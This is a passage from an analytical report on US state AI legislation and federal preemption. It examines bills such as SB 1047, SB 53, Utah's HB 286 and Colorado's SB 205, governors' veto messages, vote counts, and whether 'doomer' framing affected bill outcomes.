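The moratorium was the broadest measure. It would have given states a share of $500 million in new broadband money if they stopped enforcing their AI laws. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted more than 200 laws that the moratorium would probably have overridden. Forty state attorneys general warned that it threatened laws on deepfakes, phone scams and algorithms that set rents. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, found laws at risk in five areas, including children's online safety and the government's own use of AI. Haykel and Public Citizen both wrote as opponents, but the moratorium's broad wording gives their findings some support. A late revision shortened the moratorium to five years and tried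 to exempt child safety laws. The Senate then removed the whole provision by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

Frontier bills may still have helped start the push. The policy analyst Adam Thierer proposed a moratorium in May 2024, while SB 1047 was before the California legislature, and Obsolete calls that bill "likely a major inspiration". TechNet and Andreessen Horowitz also asked for protection specifically from state rules on developing models. But the provision that reached the Senate covered far more than they had requested. A consultant who advised its opponents told Obsolete that the provision began with companies facing AI bills in several states and went further than they had imagined.

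Trump declared in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", according to WLF (2026), and signed the executive order a month later. The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Alan Butler of EPIC has argued that the president has no authority to do so. A few days before Trump signed the order, Sacks defended "one rulebook". In the passages quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2025), his examples of bad state laws were attempts by California, Colorado and Illinois to penalize "algorithmic discrimination", which he called "ideological meddling". He was objecting to rules on automated decisions on the grounds that they were left-wing.

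Federal officials repeatedly targeted Colorado's 2024 AI law, which was the law the Justice Department went to court over. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains.

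The FRONTIER Act is the exception. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which included a three-year freeze on state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, applied only to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 53. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. It would not affect general laws or rules for businesses that use AI, so most existing state rules on automated decisions would survive unless courts interpreted "developer" broadly.

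The only proposal that singles out frontier laws is also the only one that offers federal duties in exchange. Someone who saw frontier regulation as a doomer project would have little reason to put it into federal law.

On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed replacing that clause with floor preemption, under which the federal law would override only state laws that are less protective. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build better ones with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

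A federal floor would raise standards in states without a frontier law, but it would not make the rules uniform, because every state could still go further. Companies that want one rule and companies that want none would both have reason to oppose it. Their reaction to the July text, which offered uniformity in exchange for concessions, is better evidence of which they want.

### How CCIA reached $600 billion

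Wagener estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The total has two parts.

The smaller part, $39 billion, comes from cheaper contracts. The government spends about $126 billion a year on professional services, or roughly $1.3 trillion over ten years. Wagener assumes that workers who use AI tools are 15 per cent more productive and that national rules would raise adoption by 20 per cent. He multiplies the two to get a productivity gain of 3 per cent, which is worth $39 billion over the ten years. He cites no source for the 20 per cent. The multiplication works only if that figure means 20 more workers in every hundred. If half of all workers would have used AI anyway, and preemption raised that by a fifth, only ten more in every hundred would start using it, and the saving would be about $20 billion. Contractors would also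 have to pass the whole gain on to the government in lower prices.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener starts from a Penn Wharton estimate that AI will make the economy 1.5 per cent larger by 2035, which he converts to about $660 billion in that year. He assumes the gain builds gradually from 2026, which gives about $3.2 trillion of extra output over the decade. He also assumes the government collects 17.3 per cent of that output.

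Nearly the whole estimate depends on one assumption in that second part. Wagener's table compares an economy that gets the full benefit of AI with one that gets none, and attributes the difference to preemption. But the Penn Wharton figure, as he quotes it, is an estimate of what AI will add, not what preemption will add. The $561 billion is right only if AI would contribute nothing to growth before 2036 if states kept their laws. Wagener writes only that adoption would "likely slow significantly" and that *most* of the benefit would come later. If preemption accounted for a tenth of AI's contribution, the extra revenue would be $56 billion, and the total would fall from $600 billion to $95 billion.

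Wagener had used the same method six months earlier in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) and arrived at a figure less than half as large.

| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain for workers who use AI | 25% | 15% |
| Extra adoption because of preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Savings on contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra output over ten years | $1.2 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
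| Extra tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion |

The total more than doubled because Wagener changed his forecast of AI's effect on the economy. In May he assumed a flat $120 billion of extra output a year, and in November he assumed the gain would grow every year. Neither calculation accounts for what state laws require or what it costs to obey them. He reports that states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, but he does not use those numbers to calculate the total.

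The estimate is therefore some evidence of how CCIA chose to argue for preemption, but not of what a frontier law costs. Wagener was writing for members of Congress who were looking for money, and pointed out that the savings could pay for a $2,500 cheque to every adult citizen.

### Utah's HB 286

In January 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican Utah state representative who used to work in sales at Google, introduced HB 286. Most of the bill came from SB 53, including the revenue threshold, the safety plan and the deadlines for reporting incidents, according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*. Like SB 53, it included a way to align its incident reports with future federal rules.

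The main addition was child safety. A large developer would have needed a child protection plan if its chatbot had a million monthly users and minors could foreseeably reach it (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The whistleblower protections were also broader than California's. The maximum penalty would have been $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Utah Legislature, 2026).

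Encode and the Secure AI Project, two groups concerned with catastrophe that had co-sponsored California's SB 53, also supported this bill. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* reports that Encode gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign five days before the bill became public, and that the Secure AI Project hired a former Republican speaker of the Utah House to lobby.

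A House committee approved HB 286 by 8 votes to 0 on 27 January. On 5 February the bill reached the House floor, where the Republican majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to "circle" it, which put it on hold. The House never took it up again. On 6 March, the last day of the session, the House struck the enacting clause and filed the bill with others that had not passed, according to the action history in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026).

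The bill never reached the Senate, although Broadband Breakfast reports that it died there. The confusion may come from HB 438, Fiefia's separate bill on companion chatbots, which passed the House 68 to 1 and then failed in the Senate.

On 12 February, the White House sent Kirk Cullimore, the Senate majority leader, a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), saying it was "categorically opposed" to "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The Utah House had put the bill on hold a week earlier, so the memo can't have caused that decision. But White House officials had been urging Fiefia to drop the bill for about two weeks before 15 February, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so they may have started before the floor debate.

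The administration's pressure probably kept the bill from coming back. House Speaker Mike Schultz had signed a letter in 2025 against the proposed federal moratorium, FOX 13 reported. But after the memo, he told reporters he could understand the administration's concerns. Melissa McKay, who campaigned for HB 286, told Axios that the memo had created enough confusion "to doom" the bill.

### What the White House objected to

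The memo gives no reason, and "unfixable" fits more than one. Amendments can't resolve an objection to a state making the rules, or to the people who promoted the bill. The word fits an objection to the bill's duties less well, because legislators can cut duties. The source who described the calls said the White House official had offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable.

Officials' other statements suggest that they objected mostly to state action itself. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reports that the administration wanted states to hold off on AI laws "in almost all cases" until Congress acts. The administration also opposed Florida's AI Bill of Rights, a priority of Governor Ron DeSantis, and the speaker of the Florida House refused to bring that bill to a vote. But the administration made exceptions. An official said it had "never told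 a State that it cannot enact child safety protections", and Utah's chatbot bill advanced while HB 286 was stuck.

The Utah legislators who described the administration's concerns mentioned the bill's subject. KUER (2026) reported that Senator Michael McKell, HB 286's Senate sponsor, said the White House had raised national security but did not explain the connection. Schultz also mentioned national security. Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*, adds that Utah's Republican leaders opposed state laws on how companies develop AI. That distinction would be a reason to oppose a frontier bill and allow a chatbot bill, whoever supported them.

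The third explanation, that the White House disliked the bill's backers, rests mainly on remarks Sacks made three months before the memo. He blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by billionaires in the effective altruism movement, according to Roytburg (2025). Encode and the Secure AI Project had publicly praised HB 286, so his office could easily have known that they backed it. But no official is on record as mentioning either group in connection with the bill. After the memo, the Washington Examiner said that their role had previously gone unreported. The Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket*, which portrays HB 286 as an effective altruist operation, appeared after the bill had died.

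Events in Tennessee and Nebraska help distinguish between these explanations. Republicans in both states had introduced bills similar to California's and New York's frontier laws, and Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) found that Encode and the Secure AI Project were also promoting them. After the White House intervened, legislators narrowed both bills to chatbots. The Tennessee sponsor, Ken Yager, told a committee in April that a White House phone call that morning had led to the cuts, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said his bill no longer regulated a company "simply because they are a frontier developer".

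If the administration had objected mainly to the bill's backers, narrowing the bill should not have satisfied it. If it had objected to all state regulation of AI, a state chatbot law should also have been unacceptable. The best explanation is that it didn't want states to put duties on frontier developers. Fiefia could not have made the same trade as easily, because he already had a separate chatbot bill and HB 286 would have contained little without its frontier duties. Alternatively, the White House may have become more willing to bargain between February and April, after 50 Republican state legislators complained to Trump about the pressure on Utah.

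A dislike of patchworks doesn't fully explain the objection either, since HB 286 was close to a copy of SB 53. According to Model Republic, Sacks had even praised New York's governor for bringing the RAISE Act closer to SB 53. It concludes that Sacks wants no state AI laws at all. Axios suggested a more tactical motive, which is that similar laws in several states could make SB 53 the national standard before Congress wrote one. An administration that wanted a "minimally burdensome" federal law would then have had reason to stop even a close copy of SB 53.

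The opposition to HB 286 came from the White House more than from companies. None of the reporting cited here names a company that lobbied against the bill, and Fiefia said after the session that he would keep "working with industry" on it. In June he ran for the state Senate and beat the Republican incumbent with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

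## The reasons governors gave for vetoes

The White House gave no reason for opposing Utah's bill, but governors normally explain a veto in a signed public message. Doomer framing could have decided the outcome of SB 1047 only if it persuaded Gavin Newsom, so his veto message is the first place to look for evidence that it did.

### Newsom's message on SB 1047

Newsom (2024) made two main objections. The first was that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so, and that a law about the largest ones could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". The second was that the bill ignored how people use a system, and held large models to strict standards even for basic functions, whether or not they took critical decisions, handled sensitive data or worked in a high-risk setting.

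He added that rules should be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, which seems to mean a study of how their abilities are developing. He didn't say what finding would have satisfied him.

Newsom also accepted much of the supporters' case. He agreed with Senator Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he called for safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors". He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He also rejected industry's argument that regulation should be left to the federal government, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

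On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 896, which expands the state emergency office's work on AI threats to infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). This suggests he did not see catastrophe as a doomer fantasy, although the bill was easier to sign because a state risk assessment costs companies almost nothing.

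Opponents had already made Newsom's objection about use. A business coalition's veto request, published by CCIA (2024), complained that SB 1047 regulated "the technology itself". It also cited compliance costs and liability for what third parties did with a model, neither of which Newsom mentioned. His point about small models conflicted with the investors' complaints. Andreessen Horowitz had warned that the thresholds would soon cover start-ups, whereas Newsom worried that they would miss dangerous models that cost less to build. Taken literally, his objection is an argument for a law that covers more companies.

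The bill's supporters could have answered the second objection by pointing out that a model that drafts emails for an insurance office may also be able to help someone build a biological weapon. A rule based on intended use would treat that model as harmless until someone misused it.

Neither objection seems to have been decisive, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also sets thresholds by size and regulates models regardless of how they are used. His expert working group may have changed his mind, but it had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size. More likely, he cared less about the threshold than about how heavy the duties above it were.

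### The same kinds of objection to other bills

Governor Youngkin's reasons for vetoing Virginia's HB 2094 were mostly economic. He wrote in *Governor's Veto* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025) that the bill would burden small firms and start-ups without large compliance departments. He expected it to cost the state new jobs and investment and to make new technology harder to get. He also argued that existing laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel already protected consumers, and that a rigid framework could not keep up with the industry. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had raised the issues of small businesses and existing law in its letter to him.

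Later summaries sometimes add to what Youngkin wrote. Mondaq lists nearly $30 million in compliance costs among the concerns in his veto message, but the message contains no cost estimate. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit says the veto fits the Trump administration's preference for deregulation. That preference may well have influenced Youngkin, a Republican, but he didn't give it as a reason.

On 13 October 2025 Newsom vetoed at least three AI bills, including two that business groups had fought, SB 7 and AB 1064. In his message on SB 7, which covered automated decisions at work, he objected that employers would have to send notices about "even the most innocuous tools" (California State Senate, *Governor's Vetoes*, 2025). Business groups had made a similar complaint about AB 1018. He also thought the bill's limits on employers were too broad. For example, it barred them from using customer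 ratings as a system's main input, though he said ratings can help employers reward good workers. He shared the concern of the bill's author about software that fires people, but said new state privacy regulations would partly cover the problem and he wanted to see how well they worked first.

Newsom did not repeat CalChamber's billion-dollar cost estimate for SB 7. He was willing to cite costs to the private sector, since on the day he vetoed SB 7 he also rejected a bill on health insurance for pregnant women, partly because it would raise health care spending. He may have doubted the estimate or thought his other reasons were enough.

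AB 1064 covered companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. According to Tech Policy Press, companies could have offered them to children only if the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct such as encouraging self-harm. In his veto message, printed in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025), Newsom wrote that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He argued that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely. He preferred SB 243, which he had just signed. It requires chatbot companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors that they are talking to a machine. He promised to work with legislators on another bill the following year.

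Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had similar complaints about SB 205 in May 2024 but signed it. He told legislators in a letter that the law created "a complex compliance regime" with narrow exceptions, according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. He asked industry and others to help revise it so that it would not "hamper development and expansion of new technologies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). He also hoped the law would further a national conversation.

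The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had asked Polis for a veto ten days earlier, arguing that legislators had rushed the bill and that nobody had looked for gaps in existing law. After he signed it, the Chamber said his statement "sounded more like a veto". Polis and Youngkin both worried about burdens on business but reached opposite decisions, so the objections in a governor's letter don't by themselves explain the outcome. Party may have mattered in Colorado. A Democratic majority leader had sponsored SB 205, and The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* describes the 41-22 House vote as largely partisan.

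| Bill | Rating | Decision | Reasons the governor gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Linked | Newsom vetoed it, September 2024 | Thresholds based on size; no attention to how people use a system; too little evidence |
| HB 2094 (Virginia) | Unlinked | Youngkin vetoed it, March 2025 | Burdens on small firms; lost jobs and investment; existing laws; rigid rules |
| SB 7 (California) | Unlinked | Newsom vetoed it, October 2025 | Notices about harmless tools; overly broad limits; privacy rules on the way |
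| AB 1064 (California) | Unlinked | Newsom vetoed it, October 2025 | Possible ban on minors' use; SB 243 as a better starting point |
| SB 205 (Colorado) | Unlinked | Polis signed it "with reservations", May 2024 | Complex compliance; possible harm to new technology; need for a national debate |

AB 1064 counts as unlinked because its sponsor was Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. The group also signed a letter supporting SB 53, but that letter was about harm to children too. AB 1064 was not a halt bill either, because it would have restricted who could use one kind of product.

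Newsom objected that AB 1064 might ban chatbots for teenagers and that SB 7 would ban a way of using customer ratings "altogether", but he didn't say that SB 1047 would ban anything. This is some evidence that he didn't think SB 1047 would stop companies from developing AI, although it doesn't show what he thought of its sponsors.

Newsom's second objection to SB 1047 implied that he would welcome rules for high-risk uses of AI. But he vetoed SB 7, and Youngkin vetoed HB 2094, both rules of roughly that kind, as too broad or too burdensome. So removing the link to extinction by regulating particular uses instead of frontier models would not have been enough to get a governor's signature.

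### What Newsom said in September 2024

Twelve days before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom spoke at a conference held by the software company Salesforce in San Francisco. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). He added that signing the wrong bills over a few years could have a "profound impact" on the state's competitiveness. Fortune (2024) reports that he was especially worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers.

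In the veto message, Newsom mentioned that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned about curtailing innovation. But he didn't say that the bill might drive those companies away, and he didn't mention open-source software. He had raised both concerns on stage less than two weeks before. He may have left out a third concern, about the sponsors, for the same reasons.

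At the conference, Newsom said he was weighing which risks of AI were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, a contrast Representative Zoe Lofgren had drawn when she criticized the bill. In his veto message, he again referred to "demonstrable risks" and asked for policy based on "science and fact". He may have been influenced by the critics' argument that the bill's dangers were speculative, which is a politer version of the doomer charge.

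But Newsom could want better evidence of a danger without thinking that the people who warned about it were cranks. *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that at the same conference he said he felt responsible for addressing the "more extreme concerns that I think many of us have". He said that even the technology's strongest promoters had these concerns. He would hardly have included himself if he had thought that only a fringe group feared catastrophe.

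The technology industry had good access to Newsom, whatever he thought about extinction. He made his remarks to Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, who is godfather to Newsom's oldest child. The Los Angeles Times reports that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against a recall. One of them, Ron Conway, later gave money to Leading the Future. Meta and Google spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024 lobbying the state on dozens of policies, including SB 1047.

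Newsom did not always side with the industry. In 2024 he signed SB 976, which limits "addictive feeds" for children, although Chamber of Progress and NetChoice opposed it. His decisions on driverless trucks are a closer comparison to SB 1047. In 2023 and 2024, he vetoed Teamsters-backed bills that would have required a human operator in heavy autonomous vehicles. In the second veto message he wrote about balancing worker protection with California's lead in innovation, a concern that did not depend on doomer framing.

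The companies' campaign against AB 1064 appealed to the same worry. TechNet ran social media ads urging the public to ask for a veto because the bill would harm innovation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025). According to the headline, companies were also threatening to leave California. Common Sense Media blamed the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025). The group had just lost and could be expected to blame its opponents, but the threat to leave was the kind of argument most likely to sway a governor who had said he didn't want to lose the industry. In a statement on the child safety bills he signed that day, Newsom said that California could "continue to lead in AI and technology" if it acted responsibly (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

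### What a veto message can't show

Governors write veto messages to defend their decisions in public. In his, Newsom usually praises the bill's aim, then objects that the bill is too broad, costs too much or repeats work the state is already doing. He called SB 1047 "well-intentioned" in his veto message, and in 2025 he used that phrase or "well-intended" for at least six other Senate bills he vetoed, on subjects from chemicals in ski wax to film tax credits. The compliment is therefore not evidence of his opinion of SB 1047's sponsors.

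Criticism of a bill's backers would be out of place in a veto message. Newsom also had a practical reason to avoid it, because he promised in his to keep working on AI with the legislature, where Wiener was still a senator.

A label's absence from a veto message is weak evidence that it didn't influence the governor. In Virginia, the R Street Institute had called HB 2094 European and hinted that it was ideological. Both labels should have appealed to the state's Republican governor, but his veto message uses neither. He may have found them unpersuasive, or he may have been persuaded and left them out. The same two possibilities apply to Newsom and the doomer label.

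Governors leave even less evidence of their reasoning when they sign bills. *2025 Session Governor Bill Signing Messages* (Micheli, 2025) explains that California's constitution provides for veto messages but not for signing messages, which governors add only occasionally. A governor who has the same doubts about two bills but signs only one may never explain why he signed it despite those doubts.

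Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that on a bill like SB 1047, the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was". He was probably exaggerating, but an aide who listened to those calls could say whether anyone had warned him about the sponsors. A staff memo from September 2024 would be better evidence still, because its author would have written it before anyone had to defend the veto. Emails between his office and the bill's opponents could show whether lobbyists raised the doomer charge in private while their formal letters were about liability.

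Proving that the "doomer" label mattered would require evidence that Newsom was leaning towards signing the bill and changed his mind after hearing about the sponsors. A memo calling the sponsors doomers would not be enough, because he might already have decided on a veto.

No governor has vetoed a frontier bill and later signed the same duties under another description, which would be the clearest test of whether the framing mattered. If Newsom had signed a consumer protection bill with SB 1047's audits, penalties and limits on releasing dangerous models, the duties could not explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. But SB 53 dropped those duties, and Governor Hochul had the duties in the RAISE Act cut back. The closest case is the rule against employers relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers. Newsom rejected it in 2025 as part of SB 7 and accepted it in 2026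 as part of SB 947, but neither bill concerned extinction.

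## Votes and outcomes compared across bills

A governor influenced by the reputation of a bill's sponsors would not say so in the veto message. Bills' outcomes are easier to observe. If doomer framing affected those outcomes, bills linked to it should have failed more often or won fewer votes than other bills.

| Bill | Rating | Main duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Linked | Safety tests, audits, shutdown capability | Vetoed |
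| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Linked | Safety frameworks, incident reports | Signed after weakening |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Linked | Safety plans, incident reports | Signed after weakening |
| HB 286 (Utah, 2026) | Linked | Safety and child protection plans, incident reports | Died in the House |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Linked | Safety frameworks, incident reports, annual audits | Signed |
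| SB 205 (Colorado, 2024) | Unlinked | Care against discrimination, impact assessments | Signed, then repealed before it took effect |
| SB 2 (Connecticut, 2024) | Unlinked | Similar to Colorado's | Died after a veto threat |
| AB 2930 (California, 2024) | Unlinked | Limits on discrimination by decision tools | Withdrawn by its author |
| HB 2094 (Virginia, 2025) | Unlinked | Care against discrimination, risk policies | Vetoed |
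| SB 7 (California, 2025) | Unlinked | Notices and limits on automated decisions at work | Vetoed |
| AB 1064 (California, 2025) | Unlinked | Limits on companion chatbots for children | Vetoed |
| SB 947 (California, 2026) | Unlinked | No firing or discipline by software alone | Signed |

None of the twelve bills would halt AI development, so comparing them can't show how legislators would treat a ban. A state moratorium on building data centres would slow AI development, but it would be an awkward substitute because its supporters might care about electricity costs and water. In that case, the industry's opposition would reveal little about how it responds to doomers.

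*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) describes an older law that did contain a pause. In 2022 Colorado stopped police forces and public schools from acquiring more facial recognition systems while a working group studied the matter. The law restricted public bodies that buy AI but let developers keep building it. Some Republicans voted for it, including some who had spoken against regulating insurers' use of AI the year before.

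### How legislators voted

Vote counts for three linked and three unlinked bills allow a rough comparison by party. The last column is partly calculated from the number of seats each party held.

| Bill | Rating | Votes, yes to no | Party split |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Linked | Assembly 48–16 | At least 14 of 62 Democrats did not vote yes |
| HB 286 | Linked | House committee 8–0 | Unanimous, in a chamber Republicans control |
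| SB 315 | Linked | Senate 52–5, House 110–0 | At least 12 of 19 Republican senators and 32 of 40 Republican representatives voted yes |
| SB 205 | Unlinked | House 41–22 | Largely partisan |
| HB 2094 | Unlinked | Senate 21–19, House 51–47 | Yes votes equal the Democrats' seats in both chambers |
| SB 7 | Unlinked | Assembly 45–17, Senate 28–9 | At least 15 of 60 Assembly Democrats did not vote yes |

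The comparison lacks votes for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, two of the five linked bills. A count for the RAISE Act would need to be interpreted carefully, because legislators voted in June 2025 on a much stricter text than the one that became law.

Sources report two counts of the Assembly's vote on SB 1047, 41–9 and 48–16. Both probably describe the floor vote of 28 August 2024 at different moments, since the Assembly normally holds only one floor vote on a Senate bill and both totals are too large for a committee or the 40-member Senate. A bill needs 41 of the Assembly's 80 votes, which suggests that 41–9 was the tally when the bill passed and 48–16 the tally after more members had added their votes. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) for that day shows that totals did change after a roll call. One member, for example, switched from no to yes on a bill about access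 to food and prescriptions.

SB 1047 received 16 votes against it, an ordinary number for that day. One group of 16 Republicans voted against three other bills, on land use, highways, and access to food and prescriptions. The totals don't show whether the same 16 opposed SB 1047, but the bill's reputation evidently did not lead to an unusual number of no votes.

The journal records 77 members answering the roll that morning, so about 13 of them did not vote on SB 1047. Only four did not vote on the land-use bill, and everyone voted on the highways bill. An abstention has the same effect as a no vote, because a bill needs 41 yes votes to pass, but it offends the bill's author less. Some of the 13 may have disliked the people behind SB 1047, but they may equally have been unwilling to cross Google or Nancy Pelosi, or have been out of the room. Members also did not vote on other bills, including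 16 on a weapons bill the same day, and 18 of the Assembly's 80 members were absent or abstained on SB 7 a year later.

No member voted against SB 1047 in an earlier committee vote, on 16 May 2024. Five Democrats voted yes, and Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) lists the two Republicans as "other", which covers members who voted neither yes nor no.

A lopsided vote for a bill is not always a victory for its supporters. The Colorado Senate voted 32–2 for SB 4 in 2025, but only to approve a delay, and Representative Brianna Titone, one of the bill's original sponsors, took her name off it, The Sum & Substance reported.

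### What made AI bills partisan

The votes suggest that AI bills about discrimination divided the parties more than bills about catastrophe did. Jacobson and colleagues offer an explanation, although they collected their evidence before most people had heard of the debate over AI and human extinction.

The percentages from the December 2021 survey of state legislators are rough. The survey was emailed to 7,355 legislators, and 129 legislative offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2 per cent. Nobody from California took part, and Republicans made up 65 per cent of the sample, compared with 54 per cent of all state legislators. Those who answered were probably also more interested in AI policy than their colleagues.

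Democrats and Republicans agreed more about the problem than about how to address it. About 65 per cent of respondents wanted to start regulating AI right away, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73 per cent considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. But 67 per cent of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. Republicans also gave much more weight to the views of private companies.

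Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn an AI bill into a partisan fight, which they call partisan triggers:

- **The definition of the problem.** Legislators of both parties accepted secrecy and privacy as problems, but they split once a debate turned to racial bias.
- **The policy tool.** Telling people that a company uses AI was easy to agree on. Stronger regulation was harder.
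- **The participants.** Civil rights groups on one side and business associations on the other tended to produce a familiar partisan contest, while academics appealed to both parties.
- **The policy area.** A bill that legislators treat as a criminal justice bill inherits the old quarrels about criminal justice.

They then traced these triggers through laws in three states. Idaho's 2019 bill on software that assesses defendants before trial at first required proof that the software was free of bias. After objections in committee, its Republican sponsor dropped that requirement but kept the one that opened the software to public inspection. The legislature then passed the bill unanimously. Illinois's 2019 law on AI in job interviews won support from both parties because it required little more than notice and consent. Two years later, a small bloc of Republicans opposed an amendment that made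 some employers report applicants' race.

The two Colorado cases differ mainly in who took part. In 2021, ten insurance associations opposed a bill on discrimination in AI-based insurance pricing, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. On the 2022 facial recognition bill, all six academic witnesses were in favour, only two witnesses testified against it, and Republicans split their votes.

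Extinction is not among the four triggers, and the survey did not ask about it. On the closest topic, autonomous weapons, 65 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The survey also came more than a year before the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, when hardly anyone was talking to legislators about extinction, so it can't show that such talk leaves them unmoved.

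Doomer framing could still have an effect through the third trigger, by encouraging legislators to judge a bill by its supporters, as some Republicans may have done with the insurance bill and its civil rights supporters. On this theory, SB 1047 suffered because academics were divided. Geoffrey Hinton endorsed it while Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng opposed it, so neither side could claim the support of the neutral experts. Li's role in Newsom's working group then gave SB 53 something closer to the support that Colorado's facial recognition bill had.

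Opponents evidently don't need doomer framing to call an AI risk hypothetical. At the Idaho hearings, a representative of the state's criminal defence lawyers called algorithmic bias "a theoretical potential problem" and described the bill as a solution in search of a problem. He wanted to reform the bail system and thought the bill would get in the way. Five years later, Chamber of Progress made a similar complaint about SB 1047's "imagined threats".

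Illinois is the strongest evidence against the idea that fear of catastrophe puts legislators off. In 2021, some Republicans there rejected a reporting duty that carried no penalties. In 2026, no House member voted against SB 315, a bill requiring annual audits of frontier developers, though its supporters spoke openly of catastrophe. Jacobson and colleagues had expected agreement to break down as legislators moved on to stronger tools. The difference may be due to who pays. The 2021 amendment worried defenders of small businesses, while SB 315's audits apply only to the largest developers, two of which asked for the bill to pass.

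### Pairs of bills

California's SB 1047 and Virginia's HB 2094 both passed and were vetoed, although only SB 1047 had backers who feared human extinction. A bill can therefore be vetoed without such backers. But the pair is a poor match, because party easily explains why a Republican governor vetoed a bill that passed on Democratic votes, whereas Newsom vetoed a bill from his own party.

SB 7 is a better comparison for SB 1047. Democrats passed both bills, with roughly the same number of Assembly Democrats withholding their votes, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 7 a year later. No one connected SB 7 with extinction, so its veto suggests that Newsom was willing to disappoint Democratic legislators over an AI bill for other reasons. The comparison can't rule out that extinction framing gave him an additional reason to veto SB 1047.

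SB 53 and SB 1047 had the same author and mostly the same backers, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. Links to people worried about catastrophe were clearly not enough to defeat a bill in California. It is much harder to tell whether the lighter duties, the gentler language or the expert report made the difference. The rating scale can't settle this because it records who supported a bill, not how they talked about it.

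Utah's HB 286 and Colorado's SB 205 are nearly opposites, but neither is now in force. HB 286 was linked, copied most of its duties from an existing California law, and concerned a handful of companies. SB 205 was unlinked and affected a large share of the businesses in the state. Costs to business explain Colorado's repeal well but don't explain Utah's result well, which doomer framing might. Doomer framing doesn't explain Colorado's repeal.

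Federal pressure is the obvious common factor in Utah and Colorado, since the White House opposed HB 286 and the Justice Department joined the lawsuit against Colorado. It probably mattered less in Colorado, where Governor Polis had wanted changes since he signed the law in 2024, long before the administration got involved. Nor did it stop Illinois from passing SB 315, which went further than HB 286. A White House memo presumably influences Republican leaders in Utah more than Democrats in Illinois. The party in charge of a state may therefore explain HB 286's failure better than what the bill required or who supported it.

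### A significance test on twelve bills

The table includes all twelve bills. A bill counts as failed if it died, its author withdrew it, the governor vetoed it, or legislators repealed it before it took effect.

| | Failed | Became law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Unlinked | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 12 |

Two of the five linked bills failed (40 per cent), compared with six of the seven unlinked bills (86 per cent). This is the opposite of what the outcome claim predicts, but with so few bills, the difference might be due to chance.

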